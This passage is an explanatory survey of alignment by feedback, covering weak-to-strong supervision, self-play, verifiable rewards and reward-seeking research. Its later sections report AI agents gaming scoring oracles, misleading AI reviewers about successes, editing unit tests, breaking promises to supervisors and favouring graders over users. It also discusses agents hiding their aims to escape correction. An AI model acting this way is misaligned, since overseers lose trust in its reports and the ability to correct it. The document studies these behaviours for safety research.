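Critics and debates try to improve the feedback. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how much a strong model could learn from feedback that stays poor. A small model stood in for human raters and a larger one for a future system that is more capable than people. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples, mistakes included.
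2. Train the large model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The *performance gap recovered* is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

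A student model can beat its teacher because it has already learned a great deal in pretraining, so the labels may only need to show it which task to do. But a student that fits the labels too closely will also learn the teacher's mistakes.

On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. Burns and colleagues then changed the loss so that it could reward the student for trusting its own confident predictions over the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this change raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% of the gap.

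Recovery was much worse for reward modelling, the task RLHF depends on. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as the student began to copy the teacher's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered only about 5 percentage points more.

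These results could be too optimistic because the experiments differ from human supervision in two ways. The large models had been trained on plenty of human writing at the level the researchers wanted to draw out, but there may be no such examples of abilities beyond our own. Future models will also have learned a lot about how people think, so they may imitate human errors more easily than these models imitated a smaller model's errors.

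### Later work on weak supervision

Later results on preferences are much better in the laboratory. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat preference dataset. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, for about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

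Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on other tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. But one of the agents' leading methods produced no significant improvement when tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The researchers had tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so a better attempt might succeed.

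The agents also had help that nobody could provide for questions beyond human ability. They could submit as many predictions as they liked to a program that held the correct labels and returned a score. Some used this to game the test, and on a maths task one agent ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer to each problem. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but even honest methods benefited from repeated scores based on the correct labels.

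A good result on one dataset may also fail to carry over to others. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on a weak teacher's labels and tested them on other datasets meant to capture the same quality, such as helpfulness. Many did well on the original dataset but poorly on the others. Keeping a reward model's internal activity close to that of the pretrained model improved the results. In one case, this raised the reward model's advantage over its teacher on a new dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points.

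Another approach is to give the supervisor an easier task. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), weak models criticized a stronger model's answers instead of labelling them. The stronger model improved on tests of reasoning and alignment, which suggests that a weak supervisor can give useful feedback on an answer even if it can't judge all of it.

### How could anyone check?

The important test is whether these methods help raters correctly answer questions they can't settle alone. Researchers can test this by choosing questions that experts can answer but ordinary people can't, giving the ordinary people AI assistance, and comparing their answers with the experts'. This design is called *sandwiching* because the AI's ability lies between that of the two groups.

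The choice of comparison matters as much as the questions. Assisted people should do better than they would alone, better than the AI would alone, and better than people who can simply ask the AI for advice. *Confirmation bias* reported no known public study, as of July 2025, in which human judges using debate or a similar method with a leading model did better than people who could simply ask the model for advice. The debate experiments by Carro and colleagues don't settle whether debate can do this, because the adviser in them had to defend an assigned answer.

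The test should also come after training, when the policy could have learned what fools its judges. Kenton and colleagues ran such a test with an AI judge. The judge solved only 66.7% of the new problems by itself, but the policy it supervised with a critic's help solved 74.7%. Supervision therefore made the policy better than its judge at these problems, although most of the improvement also occurred without the critic. Nobody has published a similar experiment with human judges.

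There is no direct way to check feedback on questions that even experts can't answer. Designers can plant errors and see whether raters find them, or ask for predictions and wait for the outcome. They then have to assume that a method that works on these cases will also work on the rest. The reward models tested by Le and colleagues give reason to doubt that assumption. Even with the improved method, one model slightly outperformed its teacher on the dataset it had learned from but was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the teacher on another dataset about helpfulness.

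## Where do the gains from self-play and simulated practice come from?

Critics, debates and weak teachers are all ways of coping with judgements that may be wrong. Designers can often avoid this problem in games, formal mathematics and much of programming, because a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. In *simulated self-improvement*, a system trains on experience it generates in a game or software environment that scores its attempts. The system can improve without a teacher when something outside it separates good attempts from bad ones, and how far it improves depends largely on how reliable that check is and how few resources it takes.

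### How AlphaZero learns from the rules

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game but no human games to study. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network starts with random parameters, so its first outputs are useless. Training then repeats four steps:

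1. The network proposes moves for the current position.
2. A search improves on the proposals by playing out many continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. The share of tries each move receives becomes a second set of probabilities, π.
3. The program picks moves for both players according to π until the game ends, and the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1.
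4. The network learns to predict both the search's choices and the result.

Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss for each position is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.2. The first term is 0.64 if the player goes on to win and 1.44 if the player loses. Suppose also that the network splits its probability 80 to 20 between two moves, but the search ends up favouring the other move, 70 to 30. The second term is then 1.19, and it falls to 0.61 once the network agrees with the search.

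The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess because it looks ahead. The network then learns to guess these moves without searching, so the next search starts from better guesses. The search relies on the network's own estimates of who is winning, and errors in them could mislead it, but the results of finished games correct those estimates. No rater is needed, since the rules give an exact score to any finished game, however strange the play.

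AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi champion Elmo by 90 to 8, and a version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, by 60 to 40. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that nobody had found hand-written rules of thumb that worked for Go, so programs had to learn the game from data or from self-play.

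Silver and colleagues stopped training after 700,000 steps, so their results don't show the method's limit. Chess also has a limit, which experts believe is a draw when both sides play perfectly. As players approach perfect play, fewer games show which of them is better.

### Practising against a proof checker

In formal mathematics, a proof checker serves the same purpose as the rules of a game. Lean, a widely used checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a method inspired by AlphaZero to search for proofs in Lean, and learns from the ones Lean accepts.

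In chess, a system can start by playing random moves, because every game eventually ends with a result to learn from. A theorem-proving system that started this way would hardly ever earn a reward, since random steps almost never add up to a proof. AlphaProof therefore started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the proof checker (Silver and Sutton, 2025, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*).

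People also supplied most of the problems. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how a language model turned about one million written problems into some 80 million formal statements. Some translations were bound to be wrong, and Lean can't detect this because it checks a proof only against the formal statement. A mistranslated problem is still useful for practice, but a proof of it doesn't answer the original question.

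Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, matching a silver medallist's score. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem in the competition. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the researchers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

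### Verifiable rewards in DeepSeek-R1

Language models can practise in a similar way on ordinary questions with known answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of imitating example answers, because they thought human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would discover. The resulting model, R1-Zero, earned a reward for solving a maths problem correctly or passing the tests on a programming problem. It earned another for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but neither reward depended on the content of that reasoning.

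For each question the policy wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward r_i with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If the reward depends only on correctness and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an A_i of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards are equal, which is the extreme case of low reward variance, and the policy learns nothing from the question. A fixed set of questions therefore becomes less useful as the policy improves.

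R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although no one had given it examples of this.

Guo and colleagues chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model as the policy changed would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. A comparison with a known answer doesn't become less accurate when the policy changes, although policies can exploit programmed checks too.

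The researchers did use reward models for general requests, which had no answer key. They trained the final model, R1, in a separate series of stages, starting again from the pretrained model. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved, and scores on two tests in which an AI judge compares responses to general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
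| R1-Zero, with verifiable rewards only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after imitating conversational examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1 after imitating a wider set of examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 after final training with both kinds of reward | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points, but raised one general score only slightly and lowered the other. Most of the improvement on general requests came in the last stage, when the maths score had nearly levelled off. That stage used preference rewards for only the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because Guo and colleagues found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

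The jump in the last stage may overstate how much people would prefer the final model. The helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 comparisons that another DeepSeek model made using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the policy was training for something close to that benchmark.

It is also unclear how much of R1-Zero's ability was new. AlphaZero began with random play, while R1-Zero began with a model already trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation bring it out. On this account, the checker makes the model's better habits more common rather than teaching it mathematics, and those habits let it solve problems it used to fail.

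### Models that set their own problems

If questions stop being useful once they are too easy, a system needs a steady supply of harder ones. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model both write and solve problems about short Python programs. For a program that doubles a number, the model might have to predict the output for the input 3, find an input that gives 6, or write the program from a short description and a few inputs and outputs.

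The correcting signal comes from running the code. Python first runs each proposed program to check that it works and gives the same output twice, and this also produces the right answer. Python later checks the model's solution. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say even this was optional.

A model that both writes and solves problems might write trivial ones if it were rewarded only for solving them. For writing a problem, it therefore receives 1 minus the share of its attempts that succeed, or nothing if they all succeed or all fail. The reward is 0.875 for a problem that it solves once in eight attempts and 0.125 for one that it solves seven times. The formula gives the largest rewards for problems that the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

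The researchers tested the method on existing maths and coding benchmarks that differed from the practice problems. The table shows average scores for three sizes of the same coding model.

| Parameters | Before | After | Gain in coding | Gain in maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 |

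The 7-billion-parameter model's overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. In maths, however, it averaged 39.1, while the best of the models trained on collections of maths problems averaged 45.8.

The smallest model stopped improving on tasks like its practice problems after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones kept improving. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, less than it gained from human-written problems. Apparently, a model can set itself useful work only if it is already fairly capable. The method also needs Python to determine the right answer, so a model couldn't use it to practise giving tactful advice.

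### Models that judge themselves

A model can practise on any request if it also scores its own answers. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). A 70-billion-parameter model wrote several responses to each prompt, graded them out of five, and learned by DPO to prefer those it had graded highest. The improved model then repeated the process. Over three versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, which may explain some of the gain, because AI judges tend to favour long answers.

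Here the correcting signal is the model's own ability to recognise a good answer, which can be better than its ability to write one. How much the model can improve this way depends on the kind of mistakes it makes as a judge. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, and as a judge it picks the right answer over a wrong one 70% of the time. In each round it writes two answers to each question, keeps the one it prefers, and learns to match the accuracy of the answers it kept. The table compares a judge whose mistakes are random with a judge that is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the other 30%.

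| Share of correct answers | Random mistakes | Consistent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After one round | 60% | 60% |
| After two rounds | 70% | 68% |
| After many rounds | approaches 100% | approaches 70% |

A model that judges its own work makes both random and consistent mistakes. Averaging many judgments removes the random ones, but more practice only makes the model more confident in the consistent ones. Early gains look almost the same whichever kind dominates, so they are a poor guide to when self-judging will stop helping. A game result or a failed test can reveal a mistake that the model would never notice in itself.

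### Do raters put a ceiling on performance?

Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think that human feedback has a similar limit. Their argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* runs roughly as follows:

1. Imitating people can't produce discoveries that nobody has made, and the supply of human data good enough to improve a strong system is running out.
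2. Preference feedback doesn't escape this limit, because a rater judges an action before its consequences are known.
3. A system that learns from these judgements can't discover strategies that raters underrate.
4. *Grounded rewards*, which come from measuring what happens in the world, favour a strategy that works even if nobody expected it to.

The essay concludes that relying on raters "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling" and that superhuman systems will need to learn mainly from grounded rewards. It supports this with examples and reports no new experiments.

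The distinction depends on when the judgement happens, not on whether a person makes it. Silver and Sutton count feedback as grounded if someone eats a cake and says how it tasted, but not if an expert judges the recipe in advance. By this standard, some ordinary preference feedback is already grounded. For example, someone who reads a joke and laughs has already experienced its consequence. The objection applies mainly to outputs such as medical advice, business plans and research proposals, whose results come later.

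Suppose a familiar move in a board game wins 50% of the time and a strange one wins 60%, but four in five raters prefer the familiar move. Training on game results makes the strange move more common, whereas training on the raters' choices makes it rarer. AlphaZero, which learned from the results of games against itself, found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

Silver and Sutton go too far when they write that systems trained on human feedback "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The best argument against their claim is that people can recognise outputs they couldn't produce, which is the assumption behind RLHF. The backflipping robot and Stiennon's summaries both support this assumption, and in the debate-training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, an AI judge helped train a policy that became better at maths than the judge.

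This reply does not refute their narrower claim about strategies that raters underrate. Feedback can train a policy to outperform its raters, but only up to the limit of what they can recognise. Designers can raise that limit by giving raters more time, better tools or a helpful critic, or by letting them see some of the consequences, for example by running a program before judging it. The ceiling is therefore less solid than "impenetrable" suggests, but no experiment has shown that assistance can keep raising it as systems improve.

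Grounded rewards have limits too, because an accurate measurement can still measure the wrong thing. Silver and Sutton include "likes" in their list of possible signals, along with profit and exam results, yet GPT-4o became more flattering after OpenAI added a reward based on users' clicks.

### Checkable and hard-to-check tasks in 2026

If the quality of the correcting signal determines how far training can go, AI should advance fastest where a program can check the work. The progress of AlphaProof and R1-Zero in mathematics and coding fits this prediction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in both fields. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when nobody can define success precisely or when results take a long time, as when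 a scientist picks a new line of research.

Research on AI itself has gone less well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips.

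Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after the researchers adjusted for how much it slowed training. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Two newer models didn't fully match the human method, even though they had probably seen it in their training data. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

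This task had a numerical score, so the lack of a check can't explain the failure. But each experiment took a lot of computation, and chance affected the results. AlphaProof could make many millions of proof attempts and find out immediately whether each had worked. How many times a system can use a check, and how informative each result is, may therefore matter more than whether a check exists.

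The independent evaluator METR has tested models on both kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures tasks by how long skilled people need to complete them. According to Newsroom America, METR's original results showed that the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months, and the update shows some abilities still improving exponentially. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

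AI models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The improvement on hard-to-score tasks suggests that progress can continue where automatic checking isn't possible. One possible explanation is that skills learned on checkable problems carry over. Practice on Python puzzles improved performance in maths, although maths is checkable too. In DeepSeek's experiment, reinforcement learning on reasoning did little to improve responses to general requests. Better pretraining, preference feedback and AI judges with rubrics could also explain the gains, and METR's results don't separate these causes.

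### From simulation to reality

AlphaZero's practice games were real games of chess, because chess is fully defined by its rules. Lean's rules likewise define what counts as a formal proof. Most work isn't fully defined by rules. A simulated patient, customer or power grid is only a model of the real one, and it can be wrong in important ways.

A simulator's small errors add up over a long task. If it predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right. Training makes this worse because it favours strategies that score well in the simulator, including those that succeed only by exploiting its errors, as a policy can also do with a flawed reward model.

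Real outcomes avoid these errors, but they arrive slowly. In the example of the two moves, it would take about 200 games with each to be reasonably sure the strange one was better. A program can play that many games very quickly, but the same comparison between two medical treatments would need about 400 patients and perhaps years of waiting. Silver and Sutton similarly point out that real drug trials take time however good the AI's designs are.

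Even a simulator with perfect physics would not supply a reward. Silver and Sutton say that earlier reinforcement learning failed to extend from closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill-defined. The rules of chess define checkmate, but the laws of physics don't define a good holiday or a kind letter. A simulator that can predict that a user will sleep an hour less and earn more money still can't determine whether that is a good exchange for the user unless someone has specified how the user values sleep and money.

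Designers could add simulated people who approve or disapprove of what happens, but each one needs a rule for what to approve of, and that rule is in effect a reward model. When Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on feedback from users simulated by language models, the researchers had to decide what those users would reward. More practice would have made the chatbot better at pleasing the simulated users, but it would have provided no information about real ones.

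DeepSeek had a small version of this problem with R1-Zero, which sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The mixing didn't affect its reward because only the answer and the format counted. When training R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the model slightly less accurate, but they kept it because it made the result easier for people to read, and neither the answer key nor the unit tests measure readability.

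## Do those gains make alignment by feedback easier or harder?

People still have to tell a system which results they want, however much it learns from practice. More capable systems might make this easier, because they may need only a few hints. They might also make it harder, because a system that can work out what people want can also work out what earns a high score, and training reinforces whatever scores well.

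### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton suggest combining practice and feedback on two levels. At the lower level, the system practises maximising a reward calculated from measurements of the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and step count. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and the system uses these reports to adjust which measurements count and by how much.

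Silver and Sutton imagine a neural network that computes the reward, but a weighted sum can illustrate the idea. Suppose a fitness assistant can recommend a walk before dawn, which adds 3,000 steps a day but means an hour less sleep, or a walk at lunchtime, which adds 2,000 steps and doesn't affect sleep. If the reward is one point per thousand steps, the early walk scores 3 and the lunchtime walk scores 2. The user then complains of tiredness, and the upper level adds two points per hour of sleep to the reward. The early walk now scores 1, so the assistant recommends the lunchtime walk. The new weighting also applies to every later plan, so a few complaints could guide a great deal of practice.

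Silver and Sutton see safety benefits in this arrangement. A system that keeps learning could detect that its behaviour distresses people and change course, and designers could correct a bad reward by trial and error before it does serious damage. Marklund and colleagues also saw continual updating as a possible way to avoid catastrophic proxies. But Silver and Sutton don't guarantee these benefits, and they accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when a system acts alone for long periods, and that systems which learn less from human data may be harder to interpret.

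### Training for good conduct

The two-level reward is only a sketch, but in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested the related idea that a little feedback on good behaviour can carry over to situations it never covered. They chose fifteen traits, including honesty, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations that put these traits under pressure in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, each with criteria for a good answer.

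The researchers replaced 5% of the data in a standard reinforcement learning run with these conversations. They compared the resulting model with a baseline that had the same starting point and amount of computation but used only standard data. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and public benefit, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

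Another run of the training used only conversations about health, to see how far its effects would carry over. The table gives four of the results on tests unrelated to health, in per cent (higher is better).

| Test | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacks on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Avoiding deception in its reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0 | 98.3 |
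| Avoiding general misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 |

The last difference could be due to chance, but the health-only model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 such tests. Training without any health or science conversations also improved performance on health tests.

In one control experiment, the researchers kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This brought no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven. The gains therefore depended more on what the grader rewarded than on the subject of the conversations.

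The trained model's refusal rate also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Refusals don't explain the whole gain, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests on the prompts that neither model refused. The trained model was also harder to corrupt. A prompt that told the models to give bad medical guidance cut the baseline's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's score fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336.

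Earlier research found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. Jagadeesh and colleagues present good evidence that good behaviour can spread in the same way. The reason is less clear, because a model would also score higher on alignment tests if it had become better at recognising what their graders reward. On 16 tests built from real user data, which look less like tests, the trained model did better on 14, but its average gain was only 3.6 points. Some of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to ordinary use, though some may come from the model recognising that it is being tested.

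### More capable judges

Greater ability should also help a model understand what people mean. When Jagadeesh and colleagues scored OpenAI's released models on seven of the traits, the average score rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking, though openness to correction remained a relative weakness. More capable models can also be better graders, as the results for larger reward models and for GPT-5.2 as a debate judge suggest.

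However, the work to be judged also becomes more sophisticated. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose reports persuaded AI reviewers of successes that had not happened. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated and exaggerated achieved less but looked better. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews more lenient. A better judge helps only if it improves at finding faults at least as fast as the policy improves at hiding them.

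### Manipulating the feedback

The fitness assistant could also attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, an example from Byrnes (2025), *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. If this adds 50,000 steps a day without reducing sleep, it earns 50 points, far more than either walk, and the upper level can't prevent it by changing the weight on sleep. Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, thinks that every combination of measurements in the proposal would reward something dangerous. An assistant rewarded for exam results, for instance, could bribe the examiner. If he is right, a better method of choosing between the combinations wouldn't help.

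A user whose step counter has disappeared will presumably complain, and the two-level proposal relies on such complaints. But Byrnes points out that an agent can also influence these complaints. If the user's satisfaction counts towards the reward, the agent can earn more reward by doing good work or by deceiving, pressuring or changing the user. Sycophancy is a mild form of this problem, but an agent that acts in the world for months has many more ways to get a good rating.

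When a system behaves badly, designers currently switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while and to produce impressive and profitable systems. He thinks it will fail, perhaps suddenly, once an agent plans well enough to see correction as an obstacle and get around it, for example by hiding its aims until nobody can stop it.

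His argument concerns agents that learn nearly all their behaviour from rewards. He accepts that a chatbot's kindness today is some evidence of a good disposition, because the chatbot gets most of its habits from human writing. The results on beneficial traits come from such language models, so they don't refute his argument. But he gives examples rather than a proof for his claim that every reward in the proposal is dangerous. He also believes a safe reward function probably exists, although nobody has found one.

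One reader objected that reward hacking limits capability as well as alignment. An AI that writes convincing papers with false results isn't a good researcher. Board games are hard to cheat at, which may be why AlphaZero could improve so much through self-play alone. Developers may therefore have to solve much of reward hacking before they can build extremely capable systems, and could then use the solution for alignment.

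Byrnes replied that developers can train a useful agent without solving it. They could have a person press a reward button only after confirming success, for example when the agent's earnings have reached the bank. This would work until the agent could seize the button. He added that the method would not make the agent trustworthy at alignment research, because even experts find wrong arguments about alignment convincing. The reader answered that waiting for human checks would sacrifice most of the value of automation, and that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one.

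So far, this problem has persisted as AI systems have become more capable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. This doesn't settle whether AI can reach the most extreme abilities without a solution. Another reader of Byrnes's essay thought the timing matters most, and that the dangerous case is if fixes for reward hacking fail after AI can automate AI research but before it can do alignment research. If they fail earlier, developers will have to invest in better ones. If they last until AI can do alignment research, people will have its help with what comes next.

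### What is reward-seeking?

Byrnes's argument is about future agents, but researchers can already measure whether a model behaves well because of what it thinks the grader rewards. *Reward-seeking* means choosing behaviour according to what one believes the grader rewards. It differs from reward hacking, which a policy can do by learning a fixed trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without having any idea of a grader. A reward-seeker can behave perfectly for as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

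Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research give an example from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A user asked a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved late in training, for an odd number. A stray block of data beside the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about this and disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

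In some trials, a model said that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Such open reasoning is useful evidence, but a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. Telling a model in the prompt what the grader wants isn't a reliable test either, because the model may suspect a trap.

### Measuring the grader gap

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, all written as if some claim were true. One set might describe a grader at OpenAI that gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks. The documents described what the grader and others prefer but never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, so the models could not simply copy the behaviour.

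A single belief would not be enough. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks and starts to use them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore gave the grader an opponent, which was either the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law. They trained two copies of the model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature f and the opponent prefers the alternative. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. If R is the share of outputs that have the feature, the *grader gap* is

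$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{opponent doesn't}) - R(\text{opponent wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the grader gap is 70 points. The gap is zero for a model that follows neither party and negative for one that follows the opponent.

To compare results across tests, the researchers converted each rate R to log-odds, log(R/(1−R)), before subtracting, because rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98% both count as about 1.

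They measured the gap at four points in an o3 training run that focused on ability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of the four parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints in every pairing that included the grader. Pairings without the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. Training seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general. The gap's growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

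### When honesty depends on the grader

A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and leaders who demand honesty. The other set swapped these two demands. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

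| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points early in training to 78 later. Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time, so the belief that the grader wants finished tasks hardly changed its behaviour. The belief that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its word, even though its documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. A second test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one later.

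This is partly good news for alignment by feedback, because the late checkpoint became much more honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. But the same model might stop being honest if it came to believe that nobody was checking, or that the grader no longer rewarded honesty.

### Was the measurement sound?

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method should then find that each version favours the party it was trained to please. On short Python tasks, it did so every time. In one comparison, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On the other three tests, two versions favoured their own parties, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think they trained that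 version less thoroughly, and the original model already favoured the grader.

A stronger check used models from another organisation, Redwood Research, that had learned to cheat on coding problems by editing the unit test files. On one feature of coding style in the short Python tasks, the average grader gap rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the reward-hacking version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood's staff already had the impression that Kimi K2.5 learned reward hacking less strongly. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned a general tendency to follow the grader's preferences as well as the specific trick.

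The method has several weaknesses:

- The trend over time comes from a single training run of one model family.
- Most of the tasks are short and simple, and models sometimes failed to recall the documents in more complex ones.
- The documents about one party may be more believable than those about another. This could distort any single gap, but it is a poor explanation for a gap that grows during training.
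- The researchers had to refine the documents and the training a good deal before the method worked, so a small gap in a new model could just mean that the beliefs didn't take hold.
- A future model might realise that someone had planted its beliefs.

Højmark and colleagues also found that longer reasoning and better memory of the documents didn't adequately explain the growth. The study is therefore fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking in this run. It is much weaker evidence about released models, which go through safety training afterwards.

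### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

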